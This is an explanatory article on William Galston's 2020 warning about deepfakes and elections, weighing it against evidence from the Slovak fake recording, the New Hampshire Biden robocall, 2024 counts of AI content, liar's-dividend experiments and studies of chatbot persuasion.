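# William Galston on AI-generated fakes, misinformation and the 2024 elections

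## Galston's warning about fake recordings and elections

William Galston is an American political theorist who has written about election campaigns and worked in them. He is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and writes a weekly column for the Wall Street Journal. According to his Brookings biography, *William A. Galston*, he took part in six presidential campaigns and was President Clinton's deputy assistant for domestic policy from 1993 to 1995. Before Brookings he was a professor and acting dean at the University of Maryland's School of Public Policy.

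In January 2020 Brookings published Galston's *Is Seeing Still Believing?*, a short report about AI forgeries and that year's presidential election. Galston feared that forged recordings would fool voters, and thought it even worse that candidates could dismiss real recordings as forgeries. No known statement by Galston from 2023 or later addresses AI fakes in elections, so it makes sense to read the report as an early forecast and not as a comment on 2024. Brookings attributes the conclusions of each publication solely to its author, so his colleagues' later writing about AI doesn't show what he thought.

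A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, video or imagery that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Generative AI is the wider category of software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. A cheap fake is a real recording that misleads because someone has cut, slowed or relabelled it without using AI. One example is the crudely altered video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that Facebook refused to remove, which Galston mentions near the end of his report. Misinformation is any false or misleading content, and disinformation is misinformation that people spread to deceive.

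The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a politician gains by dismissing a true report or recording as fake. Microtargeting, which Galston did not discuss in 2020, means fitting a political message to the traits of a small group or a single voter. The debate over remedies also involves Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Provenance labels, also part of that debate, are marks or data records that show where a piece of media came from and whether AI made or changed it.

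### The argument of 2020

Galston began with a headline from the front page of the New York Times business section on 25 November 2019: "Spot the deepfake. (It's getting harder.)" He thought few readers would have known what it meant a year earlier. The second half of his warning depends on this new awareness, since a politician can only dismiss a real recording as a deepfake if the audience has heard of deepfakes.

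Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, had told the Times that detection would work reasonably well in the short term, but that in the longer run it would be "impossible to distinguish between the real pictures and the fake pictures". Galston wrote that this point might arrive "as early as later this year", in time for the presidential election.

Galston based the date on a face-swapping technique that a team of Israeli researchers had announced in August 2019. Earlier methods needed long, repeated training on the two faces being swapped. The new one worked on any pair of people, saved hours or even days, and ran without expensive hardware. The team also released its model publicly, arguing that defenders needed access to it, and Galston concluded that the technology's spread seemed inevitable.

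That is decent evidence that face-swaps were about to get cheap, but much weaker evidence that nobody would be able to tell them from real footage by November 2020. A forgery can cost almost nothing to make and still be detectable, and Kambhampati gave no year for his prediction. Galston hedged with "may", but this is still the boldest of his dated forecasts and the least supported.

Galston had more support for the claim that making fakes was outpacing detecting them. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California at Berkeley, estimated that people working on video synthesis outnumbered those working on detection by 100 to 1. Farid also said that deepfakes were "buggy and flickery" in January 2019 and that he had never seen anything improve as fast as they did over the following nine months. Galston added in a footnote that advances in detection can also help forgers,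 a point he took from Alex Engler, who had written on deepfakes for Brookings. A forger with access to a published detector can keep adjusting a clip until it passes.

Galston stated flatly that even if reliable detectors existed in the autumn of 2020, they would work more slowly than the forgers, and false clips could dominate the news "for days or even weeks". He added that if the detectors gave less than certain results, as he expected many would, technology companies would hesitate to label likely fakes.

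Researchers at Berkeley and the University of Southern California, funded by Google and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, were building a detector that learned a person's habits of speech and movement. Galston reported that it had reached 92% accuracy under experimental conditions, but cautioned that the success might not last. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Galston's, that the detector was 92% accurate on both real and fake clips, and that 10 of every 1,000 political clips in circulation were fake. It would catch about 9 of the 10 fakes but also flag about 79 of the 990 real clips, so roughly nine in ten flagged clips would be real. A platform that labelled every flagged clip as fake would mostly discredit true recordings, which would help anyone trying to pass off a real recording as fake.

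The forecast of days or weeks also depends on the public having to wait for a forensic verdict, which is not always the case. Galston himself describes a counterexample from Belgium, where a political party made a deepfake of President Trump telling Belgians to leave the Paris climate agreement. In his account, the uproar subsided when the party's media team admitted the forgery, and no detector was involved. But the admission came only after the uproar, and a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to admit to a fake.

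### True recordings and the voter's own side

Galston introduced the other half of the problem with a scene from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. Chicolini, disguised as the president of Freedonia, tells Mrs Teasdale that he never left the room. When she objects that she saw him go, he asks, "Well, who you gonna believe? Me or your own eyes?"

Galston then gave three cases from American campaigns:

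- In 2008 someone recorded Barack Obama telling a small gathering that people in hard-hit areas often responded by clinging to guns and religion.
- In 2012 a recording caught Mitt Romney saying to donors that 47% of Americans were content to rely on the government for their basic needs.
- In 2016 Hillary Clinton called many Trump supporters a "basket of deplorables".

Nobody disputed that the recordings were accurate. Galston wrote that campaign operatives in 2020 "will have technological grounds" for disputing recordings like these, and that people who attended a private event might add to the confusion by giving conflicting accounts of it. Nick Dufour, a research engineer at Google, had said that deepfakes were already letting people dismiss otherwise compelling video as fake. Galston was describing the "liar's dividend", though he did not use the phrase.

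Galston's forecast is fairly modest. He said operatives would have grounds for a denial, but offered no evidence on whether they would use them or whether anyone would believe the denial. A candidate who denies a remark made to a room full of donors also risks having one of them confirm it to a reporter.

This part of the warning is sturdier than the first because it requires so little technology. Fooling voters requires forgeries that are good, timely and widely seen. A false denial requires only a public that knows such forgeries are possible, and by Galston's account of the Times headline, that condition already held in late 2019. Either danger could occur in an election without the other, so the two parts of the warning have to be tested separately.

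The last step in Galston's argument is how voters would respond once they could no longer trust recordings. He quoted Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, who feared that "even truth will not be believed" and recalled pictures and tapes that had changed history, such as those of the man in front of the tank at Tiananmen Square, Nixon on the telephone and the concentration camps. Galston concluded that voters faced with what he called "epistemological anarchy" would be more likely than ever to stay in their partisan bubbles and believe only the politicians and media figures who shared their orientation. Persuading people across party lines with evidence, already harder than in earlier decades, would get harder still.

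This claim is the closest to Galston's own field. In August 2020, The Wall Street Journal's *William A. Galston* page listed the implications of political polarization among his current research subjects. Yet he gave this claim the least support. He cited no study of how people respond when they learn that video can be faked, and he set no date. The inference is somewhat plausible, since voters who cannot check a clip may fall back on whoever they trusted before. But they might equally turn to a newspaper with a record of accuracy, or stop paying attention to clips. And because Galston traced the trend to a divided media and to a surge in polarization that began long before deepfakes, a later rise in partisan distrust would not by itself show that fakes had caused it.

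### What came from Chesney and Citron

A good deal of the alarm in the report belongs to Chesney and Citron, whose article on deepfakes and democracy was about to appear in the *California Law Review*. Galston called their account of the threat comprehensive and summarised it in a list. Deepfakes, on this account, will be able to:

- warp public debate
- interfere with elections
- wear away people's trust in institutions
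- leave journalism weaker
- deepen social divisions
- put public safety at risk
- do lasting harm to the reputations of prominent people, including officials and candidates

These claims describe what fakes could do, without giving dates or probabilities. That makes the list useful for thinking about what could go wrong, but almost impossible to refute. One could check whether a fake ruined someone's reputation by examining the clip and what happened to the victim, but an erosion of trust would show up, if at all, in years of survey data that also reflect many other causes.

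The line that a well-timed forgery could tip an election is also theirs. Galston's sentence ends with "they warn", but the Brookings layout repeats it as a display quotation without those two words, so a reader who skims the page will think Galston was making the claim himself. He plainly took the danger seriously, but he reported it as other people's warning. It describes what could happen in a close race and is not a forecast for 2020 or any other year.

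Chesney and Citron also suggested that a foreign operation might go beyond the tweets and Facebook posts of 2016. Russia might instead circulate a fake video of a white police officer shouting racial slurs, or of Black Lives Matter activists calling for violence. Chris Meserole and Alina Polyakova, two Brookings researchers, had written in 2018 that the West was "ill-prepared" for a wave of such fakes. Galston himself went further than any of them, writing that a deepfake of President Trump ordering US forces to deploy against North Korea could trigger a nuclear war.

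To show that the problem was already global, Galston listed incidents abroad, only one of which, a Belgian video, was a confirmed deepfake. In Gabon, a suspected deepfake may have contributed to an attempted coup. In Malaysia, another suspected deepfake figured in a failed effort to drive out the economic affairs minister. The confrontation between Saudi Arabia and Qatar may have started with a fake news story that attributed invented quotations to Qatar's emir, a kind of disinformation that doesn't require AI. In France in 2017, Emmanuel Macron's team fought off a Russian disinformation campaign that Galston called high-tech, though he did not say it used deepfakes. In none of these incidents did a forged recording change the result of an election, and Galston did not claim that one had.

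Galston doubted that the efforts then under way in Congress, government and industry would come together in time for the 2020 vote. He ended by proposing a temporary team of experts that would judge alleged fakes within 24 hours and could become permanent if it worked in 2020.

### Galston on AI since then

Galston wrote about AI in the Journal again in 2025, on other subjects. In *AI Doomsayer*, a column of 26 August headlined "Should We Believe the AI Doomsayers?", Galston (2025) disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who fears that a machine at least as intelligent as humans could develop goals at odds with those of its makers and threaten human survival. Galston thought this fear was excessive. He pointed out that Google researchers had published a long assessment of the same risks and proposed defences, and that two Princeton computer scientists expected AI to remain manageable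 for the foreseeable future.

The dangers he accepted were more immediate. AI could disrupt white-collar work, and chatbots could fail to recognise suicidal thoughts in people who used them as therapists, or feed the grandiosity of needy users. He noted that these chatbot harms arise when a system is too closely aligned with its user and offers support when a warning would do more good. He wanted business, government and technologists to find a path "between complacency and panic". Readers who remember his 2020 sentence about nuclear war may find the tone much calmer, though the two pieces deal with different dangers and he retracts nothing from the earlier one.

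Galston (2025), in *AI and White-Collar Politics*, dealt more directly with elections. In the column, which the Journal published online on 4 November, he observed that the loss of manufacturing jobs in the 2000s had affected American politics and predicted that disruption to desk jobs would do the same. He compared this disruption with two earlier declines. Agriculture's share of the workforce fell from about half when industrial capitalism took off in the late nineteenth century to about 1.6% by 2023, and manufacturing's fell from about a third in the 1950s to about 8% in 2025. He thought the current change might be the fastest, and cited the $360 billion that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had together put into capital spending over the previous year. On this account, AI would affect voters through the labour market even if no recordings were faked.

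By September 2026 Galston was discussing current proposals for dealing with AI safety concerns. He and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, joined Darrell West on the Brookings podcast TechTank for an episode called *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*.

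## Whether fake content misled voters in 2024

Galston wrote in 2020 that forgeries nobody could tell from real footage might arrive in time for that November's presidential election. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that Americans had much the same fears in 2020 as in 2024, and that the 2020 fears did not come true. They give no count of fakes for 2020, so their judgment of that year is cursory. The 2024 elections are a better test because by then anyone could make realistic audio or images by typing a short request.

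Galston's Brookings colleague Elaine Kamarck emphasised the damage a single falsehood can do. In October 2024, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Virtual Public Forum Election 2024 Technology and Electoral Dynamics*, she described what followed the false story about immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. After Donald Trump repeated the claim in a presidential debate, the city received 33 bomb threats, evacuated public buildings and had state police in its schools. The harm was serious, but the story didn't need AI, and the bomb threats aren't evidence of how it affected votes.

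In Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, written before most of the year's elections, Valerie Wirtschafter tried to measure how common AI fakes were. She looked at Community Notes, a programme on the social network X that lets eligible users attach corrections to misleading posts. A little over 1% of the more than 300,000 notes written in the previous year mentioned AI or a related term. She also checked about 1,300 claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated false since the launch of ChatGPT, and found such terms in 6% of the assessments.

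The 1% is a share of notes, not of posts or views. One post can attract several notes, and a note on a post with ten million views counts the same as a note on a post with ten. Volunteers also can't flag a fake they don't recognise, and Wirtschafter thought both of her figures were probably undercounts. Still, volunteers would presumably have mentioned AI far more often if AI fakes had flooded X, so the measure is good evidence that they didn't. It is nearly useless for ruling out a single well-timed forgery, particularly one that spreads by telephone or private message.

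### The Slovak recording

Much of the alarm going into 2024 came from a fake two-minute recording that surfaced two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. In it, voices resembling those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and the investigative journalist Monika Tódová planned to buy Roma votes, manipulate the count and bribe journalists. Someone had pieced the conversation together from other recordings and edited it with AI.

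Ondřej Kundra traced its spread in The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023). An anonymous account on the messaging service Telegram posted it first. Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court with more than 10,000 Telegram followers, passed it on, and a former member of parliament posted it on Facebook, where users quickly shared it more than 2,000 times. A fact-checker at the news agency AFP concluded that more than 100,000 people had seen it on Facebook and at least 30,000 more on Instagram. Nobody knows how many heard it on Telegram or received it by chain email.

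Tódová thought the clip was too silly for anyone to believe, then heard from friends whose college-educated colleagues had believed it. Experts identified the forgery fairly quickly. TikTok acted by early afternoon and Meta had begun blocking posts by late evening, much faster than the days or weeks Galston had feared. But Slovak law imposes a 48-hour silence before an election, so the media and the government could not publish specific statements about the fake, and the police could only warn of AI-made recordings in general terms.

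Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, beat Progressive Slovakia by 22.94% to 17.96%. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, describe how the defeat of Progressive Slovakia's leader, Šimečka, "despite leading in the polls" fed speculation that a deepfake had swung the election. The final polls don't really show such a lead. Seven polling firms' last surveys included five with Smer ahead and two with Progressive Slovakia ahead by 0.3 points. Deloy (2023), in *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia*, reports that the polls had forecast Smer's win, though by a smaller margin.

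Those seven surveys average about 20.4% for Smer and about 17.8% for Progressive Slovakia. Šimečka's party therefore did about as well as expected, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the recording drove its voters away than with the idea that the recording brought out extra voters for Fico. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording played a key role in mobilising voters, but describes its own analysis as speculative because so little data was available.

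The exit polls did put Šimečka first. The Slovak Spectator reported that the firm Focus approached 20,000 people right after they had voted and found Progressive Slovakia ahead by 23.5% to 21.9%. Anyone the recording had persuaded would already have voted differently by then, so the fake can't explain the gap between the exit poll and the result. De Nadal and Jančárik point instead to distrustful Fico supporters who would not talk to pollsters. If such refusals can produce errors of several points, the smaller gap between the earlier polls and the result isn't much evidence of persuasion either.

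The size of Smer's lead also makes it seem unlikely that a deepfake put Fico in first place. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia, so roughly 74,000 people would have had to switch between the two parties to create that lead. That is more than half of the fake's known audience on Facebook and Instagram, some of whom surely supported Smer already. These figures don't prove that the fake had no effect, because its audience elsewhere was unknown and the silence period also stopped polling.

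De Nadal and Jančárik think the focus on the recording obscures why Fico's message appealed to voters. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, more than half believed narratives about election manipulation, and many had long felt an affinity with Russia. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much difference the recording made, since a distrustful public might also believe a fake about vote-rigging. The two researchers accept this, and note that prominent politicians made matters worse by sharing the clip as genuine.

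### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary of 23 January 2024, voters began receiving calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote. According to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the political consultant Steve Kramer was responsible, and the calls displayed the phone number of a prominent New Hampshire political operative. CyberScoop reported that Kramer was working at the time for the campaign of Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden. Starks (2024) said in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* that making the fake took an acquaintance's help, publicly available software and $150.

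The size of the audience is uncertain. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) cited the call-monitoring service Nomorobo's estimate of 5,000 to 25,000 calls. New Hampshire Public Radio's *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden back to Texas* (2024) gave a figure of roughly 20,000 people. The FCC based its fine on 3,000 calls with a false caller number. Not everyone who was called necessarily heard the whole message.

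Biden won easily, although his supporters had to write in his name. He had not filed for the primary because its date conflicted with his party's schedule, Government Technology explained. The call was an attempt to keep people at home, and Biden's margin of victory doesn't show how many stayed there, so it isn't evidence that the call failed. Turnout in an ordinary primary would also be a poor baseline, because the write-in campaign was unusual.

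A researcher with the list of dialled numbers could compare turnout among the people called with turnout among similar Democrats whom Kramer's system had not called. Without that comparison, any estimate of the effect is a guess. If 1% of 20,000 recipients had obeyed, the call would have kept 200 people from voting, too few to matter in this primary but enough to decide many town elections. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt many people obeyed, because the trick works only on someone who believes the president personally phoned to tell them not to vote. They add that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message.

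### What researchers counted

By the middle of 2025 there were enough counts to compare. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, collected them from several countries and concluded that AI's influence on the 2024 elections had been overestimated. The main figures in their review are these:

| Place or organisation | Material examined | AI-made content |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen, about 1% |
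| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in the general election | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in both elections | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked | About 6% |
| Meta platforms worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | Less than 1% |
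| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

These figures measure different things, so they shouldn't be averaged. Like Wirtschafter's notes, they mostly count items without weighting them by audience. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and Meta was reporting on its own platforms. Still, so many separate counts would be unlikely to come out this low if AI fakes had made up a large part of election misinformation.

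Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and sorted them by whether the maker intended to deceive. They found no such intent in 39 cases. Among these, several candidates had openly used AI to improve their campaign material, and one in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to meet voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

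On their account, AI was mostly a new way to do something that was already cheap. The News Literacy Project's record of US election misinformation supports this, with cheap fakes appearing seven times as often as AI-made content. I find the cost comparison less convincing for someone who wants different recordings for hundreds of local races, since a few hundred dollars each adds up.

### Why the effects may have been small

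Simon and Altay doubted the predictions before the 2024 elections, and they argue mostly from older research on persuasion. They cite a review of 40 field experiments, plus nine new ones, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with small effects on turnout. If professional campaigns with billions of dollars struggle to influence voters, anonymous forgers probably will too.

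A fake also has to reach people. AI makes clips cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give people more attention to spend on them, and most people get their political news from a few sources they already trust. Those who consume a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out and already agree with it. Simon and Altay think such people care more about the story and who is telling it than about how good the fake is, so a miscaptioned photograph often works as well as a deepfake.

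The argument is weakest where it infers the effect of forgeries from the effect of advertising. Voters know what an ad is and discount it, whereas a convincing recording of a candidate planning fraud looks like news. The finding of zero effect also concerns general elections, where party loyalty strongly influences votes, but the New Hampshire election was a primary. Simon and Altay themselves conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones.

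*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the shortage of deceptive fakes. It reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational risks. That restraint would depend on creators having a reputation to lose, and the anonymous account in Slovakia had none.

Preparation may also have helped. An interviewee in Axios' *Measuring disinformation in elections is becoming outdated* (2024) called foreign disinformation around the US vote a "nothing burger", but warned against discounting the work people had done beforehand. Another pointed out that most nationally significant races were settled on election night or soon after, which left little time for false claims about a disputed count.

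### The case for a larger effect

Two days after the US election, Darrell West argued in Brookings' *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative* (2024) that falsehoods had shaped how voters saw the candidates, immigration, crime and the economy. His examples included the Springfield story, a fake picture of Kamala Harris embracing Jeffrey Epstein, and a Russian-made video of a supposed Haitian immigrant who claimed to have voted in two Georgia counties. Social media, mainstream coverage and the candidates' speeches spread these stories far beyond the people who first posted them.

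West argues persuasively that false stories took up much of the campaign, but his evidence that they changed opinions is weaker. He shows that many voters held views at odds with official statistics on crime, the border and the economy, but he does not compare people who encountered the false claims with people who didn't. Voters can also resent high prices without anyone deceiving them, and West himself says Galston argues persuasively that harsh judgements about inflation and immigration hurt Harris. Many of the falsehoods came from politicians speaking in public, so even if disinformation had a large effect, it would not follow that AI did.

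The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* takes a position between West and the sceptics. It found that the worst predictions for 2024 had not come true and that nobody had identified a direct, quantifiable effect on an election's outcome, but it expects greater effects in future. It describes incidents from the United States, India and Brazil but gives no counts or method for estimating their influence, so its forecast is a judgement.

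Small effects are hard to find even when they matter. In a poll of 1,000 people, the margin of error for a party on 20% is about 2.5 points either way, so a fake that moved one voter in a hundred would have an effect too small to distinguish from sampling error. A shift of that size could have changed the outcome in Slovakia. The three parties that analysts expected to govern together won 79 of the 150 seats, and the smallest of them, the Slovak National Party, cleared the 5% threshold to enter parliament by fewer than 20,000 votes. If it had missed the threshold, the other two would probably have fallen short of a majority. There is no evidence that the recording won the party those votes, but the polls could not have detected such a small effect.

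Wirtschafter expected fakes like the Biden call to be harder to detect in state and municipal contests, where resources and attention are limited. Simon and Altay also acknowledge that AI content could have more influence where little other information circulates. The reassuring counts from 2024 come mostly from national elections and large platforms, so they are much weaker evidence about council races covered by one local reporter or none.

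### Elections since 2024

No known count of the same breadth covers the 2025 elections or the US midterms of November 2026. The 2024 figures can't be assumed to apply to them, because the tools have improved and some of the American preparation is gone. In Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, a speaker said the federal government had withdrawn training, free security services and support for sharing threat information from election officials over the previous year and a half. If those measures helped limit the harm from fakes in 2024, officials went into the midterms with less protection against the same kinds of fakes.

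## Whether AI weakened trust or made persuasion more precise

AI could affect an election even if nobody believed a forgery. Politicians could dismiss real recordings as deepfakes, as Galston feared, and campaigns could use AI to try to persuade voters in one-on-one conversations.

### Denying true stories

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely claiming that something is fake. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, and cited Galston's 2020 report to support the point that such claims are hard to disprove.

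Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. The scandals were offensive or embarrassing remarks, similar to Galston's examples. In four of the five studies, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement calling the story false or the video a deepfake. One version appealed to general uncertainty about what is true, and the other blamed political opponents to encourage supporters to rally behind the politician.

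In the first study, in February 2021, about 44% of people who read about the scandal in text and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim of misinformation. A repeat in November 2022 produced a similar fall, from 58% to about 49%. When participants in the first study watched the scandal on video, neither version of the claim had a significant effect on support.

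Galston thought deepfakes would give campaign operatives a reason to dispute recordings. The video result counts against that worry, because denials worked best when there was no recording to dispute. Politicians could deny written reports long before AI. In the third study, claiming misinformation won slightly more support than a plain denial, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the liar's dividend may therefore be the ordinary benefit of denial. Schiff and colleagues also suggest that plain denials may work better than they used to because people now know how much misinformation there is.

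The comparison between text and video isn't perfect. Someone who calls a video a deepfake is claiming that somebody went to the trouble of making one, which may be harder to believe than a simple denial of a written story. The experiments also didn't test audio alone, although the fakes in Slovakia and New Hampshire were both audio.

Video may not keep its advantage. In the November 2022 study, the denial that blamed opponents did raise support after a video scandal, by 0.14 standard deviations, although the appeal to uncertainty still failed. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first study. If familiarity makes the denial more believable, video's advantage should shrink further. But the second study was also run just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and on a different survey platform. In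 *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), the same researchers warned that false claims might become more effective as awareness grew.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) later found that a politician who falsely called a damaging video a deepfake got higher ratings for leadership than one who apologised. This is some evidence that the advantage is fading, but it is weaker than it looks because an apology confirms the scandal. The experiment shows that lying can work better than apologising, but not whether it works better than staying silent.

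### The Harris crowd and a case from Sudan

In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-made. Thousands of people had been there, and news organisations had their own pictures of the crowd.

This is close to what Galston predicted, since a politician used AI as a reason to reject a real image. But Trump was disputing evidence of a rival's popularity, while the politicians in the experiments were defending themselves. Other footage made his claim easy to refute, though we can't infer from this how many of his supporters rejected it. A remark at a private fundraiser, with one recording and a few dozen witnesses, would be harder to authenticate.

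A case from Sudan is more like the experiments. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic recording as AI-made in July 2023, arguing that anyone could obtain the voice samples needed to fake it. The public trusted his tweet less than one containing an actual deepfake, and some people cited his bad reputation as a reason. This single case suggests that a denial works badly for a politician people already distrust.

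### Trust in the media and in one's own side

Galston also expected voters who couldn't trust recordings to believe only their own side. Schiff and colleagues found little sign of this. The denial that blamed opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party, but also by 0.17 among members of the opposing party. Voters who believed only their own side would presumably have ignored an opposing politician's denial.

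The false claims also did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was lower than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporting was accurate. Participants reacted to a single claim, so the results don't rule out damage from years of repetition. Trust also had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media.

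WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments with 5,724 people in the autumn of 2020. Participants were more likely to doubt a scandal that hurt their own party, whatever the evidence for it. Galston feared this behaviour, but it doesn't seem to depend on whether people think video can be faked.

Surveys show that people are worried about deepfakes, but not that deepfakes have made them less trusting. In a British survey, *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 90% of respondents were concerned about deepfakes, while 18.8% said they had encountered pornographic ones made without consent and 9% ones used for fraud. Reported exposure misses any fake that people took for real, but the gap suggests that much of the concern comes from hearing about deepfakes. Similar worry was already common in 2019, when 90% of Americans in a Pew survey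 cited by Schiff and colleagues said altered videos and images caused confusion. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts feared voters would start doubting what was real, but this fear doesn't show that trust has fallen.

*False failures, real distrust* provides some direct evidence that deepfakes can weaken trust in government. The experiment used a deepfake of an infrastructure failure and included about 300 people in the United States and a similar number in Singapore. Americans who saw the deepfake had an average government mistrust score of 3.48, modestly higher than the 3.19 for those who didn't. In Singapore there was no difference. But the American viewers may have lost trust because they believed the failure had happened. If so, they were simply deceived, and the result doesn't show that knowing about deepfakes makes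 people doubt everything.

### Whether personalised messages persuade better

The claim that AI would make microtargeting powerful comes from other writers, not Galston. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* argues that campaigns have had to profile voters and write a separate message for each group, usually with no chance of a dialogue, and that language models may soon remove those limits. Sara Fagen, who was White House political affairs director under George W. Bush, expects a campaign eventually to send 20 million voters 20 million different campaigns at the press of a button, though "probably" not by 2028 (Pazzanese, 2026, *You like Ike. But AI will help campaigns*).

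Cheap personalised messages matter only if they persuade people better than general ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a chatbot. To personalise the conversation, the researchers gave some models the participant's initial view and the reasons for it. They trained others on data that also included age, gender, party and similar details.

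Personalising added 0.43 percentage points on average, and never more than 1 point with any method. Other changes made much more difference:

| Change | Added persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |
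| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Personalising accounted for very little of the 9.4-point average effect across the conditions. The comparison may understate the value of tailoring, because a chatbot with no data about a person can still respond to what that person writes. Campaigns also collect data to decide whom to contact, but the experiments tested only what to say to voters. Still, the experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a profile of each voter gives AI special power over them.

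Like the British experiments, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage from interactive messages, which conflicts with the large benefit of conversation in the British experiments.

### What makes chatbots persuasive

In the American part of a study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, 2,306 people exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, with about a third remaining a month later. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report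 that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in roughly six minutes. In a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits, perhaps because people had weaker views about the measure than about Trump.

Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two figures aren't equivalent, because a voter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris will almost certainly still vote for Trump. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adds that comparisons with advertising effects from earlier experiments have limited value because the participants and settings differ.

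Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version about 12. On this evidence, AI persuades by supplying a lot of information quickly, which is almost the opposite of aiming a message precisely.

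Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. A campaign could therefore use a chatbot to mislead voters without imitating anyone's face or voice. Galston focuses on recordings and leaves out this danger.

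When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the persuasive effect had worn off. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically insignificant 0.4. This fading matters less to a campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election.

### What campaigns were doing in 2026

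By 2026, campaigns were using chatbots to text with voters. A Republican strategist quoted in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) said that in almost all cases a person wrote and sent the first message, and the AI took over when someone replied. The bots also recorded what voters cared about, which campaigns could use to shape later messages. One supplier, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and roughly 50 by July 2026.

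Getting voters to talk is the main difficulty. Participants in the experiments had signed up for a study, and in the 2026 experiment their conversations with the persuader lasted a median of 14 minutes. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another supplier, told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people replied to its texts, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied exchanged ten or more. So between 0.5% and 2% of the people contacted exchanged that many.

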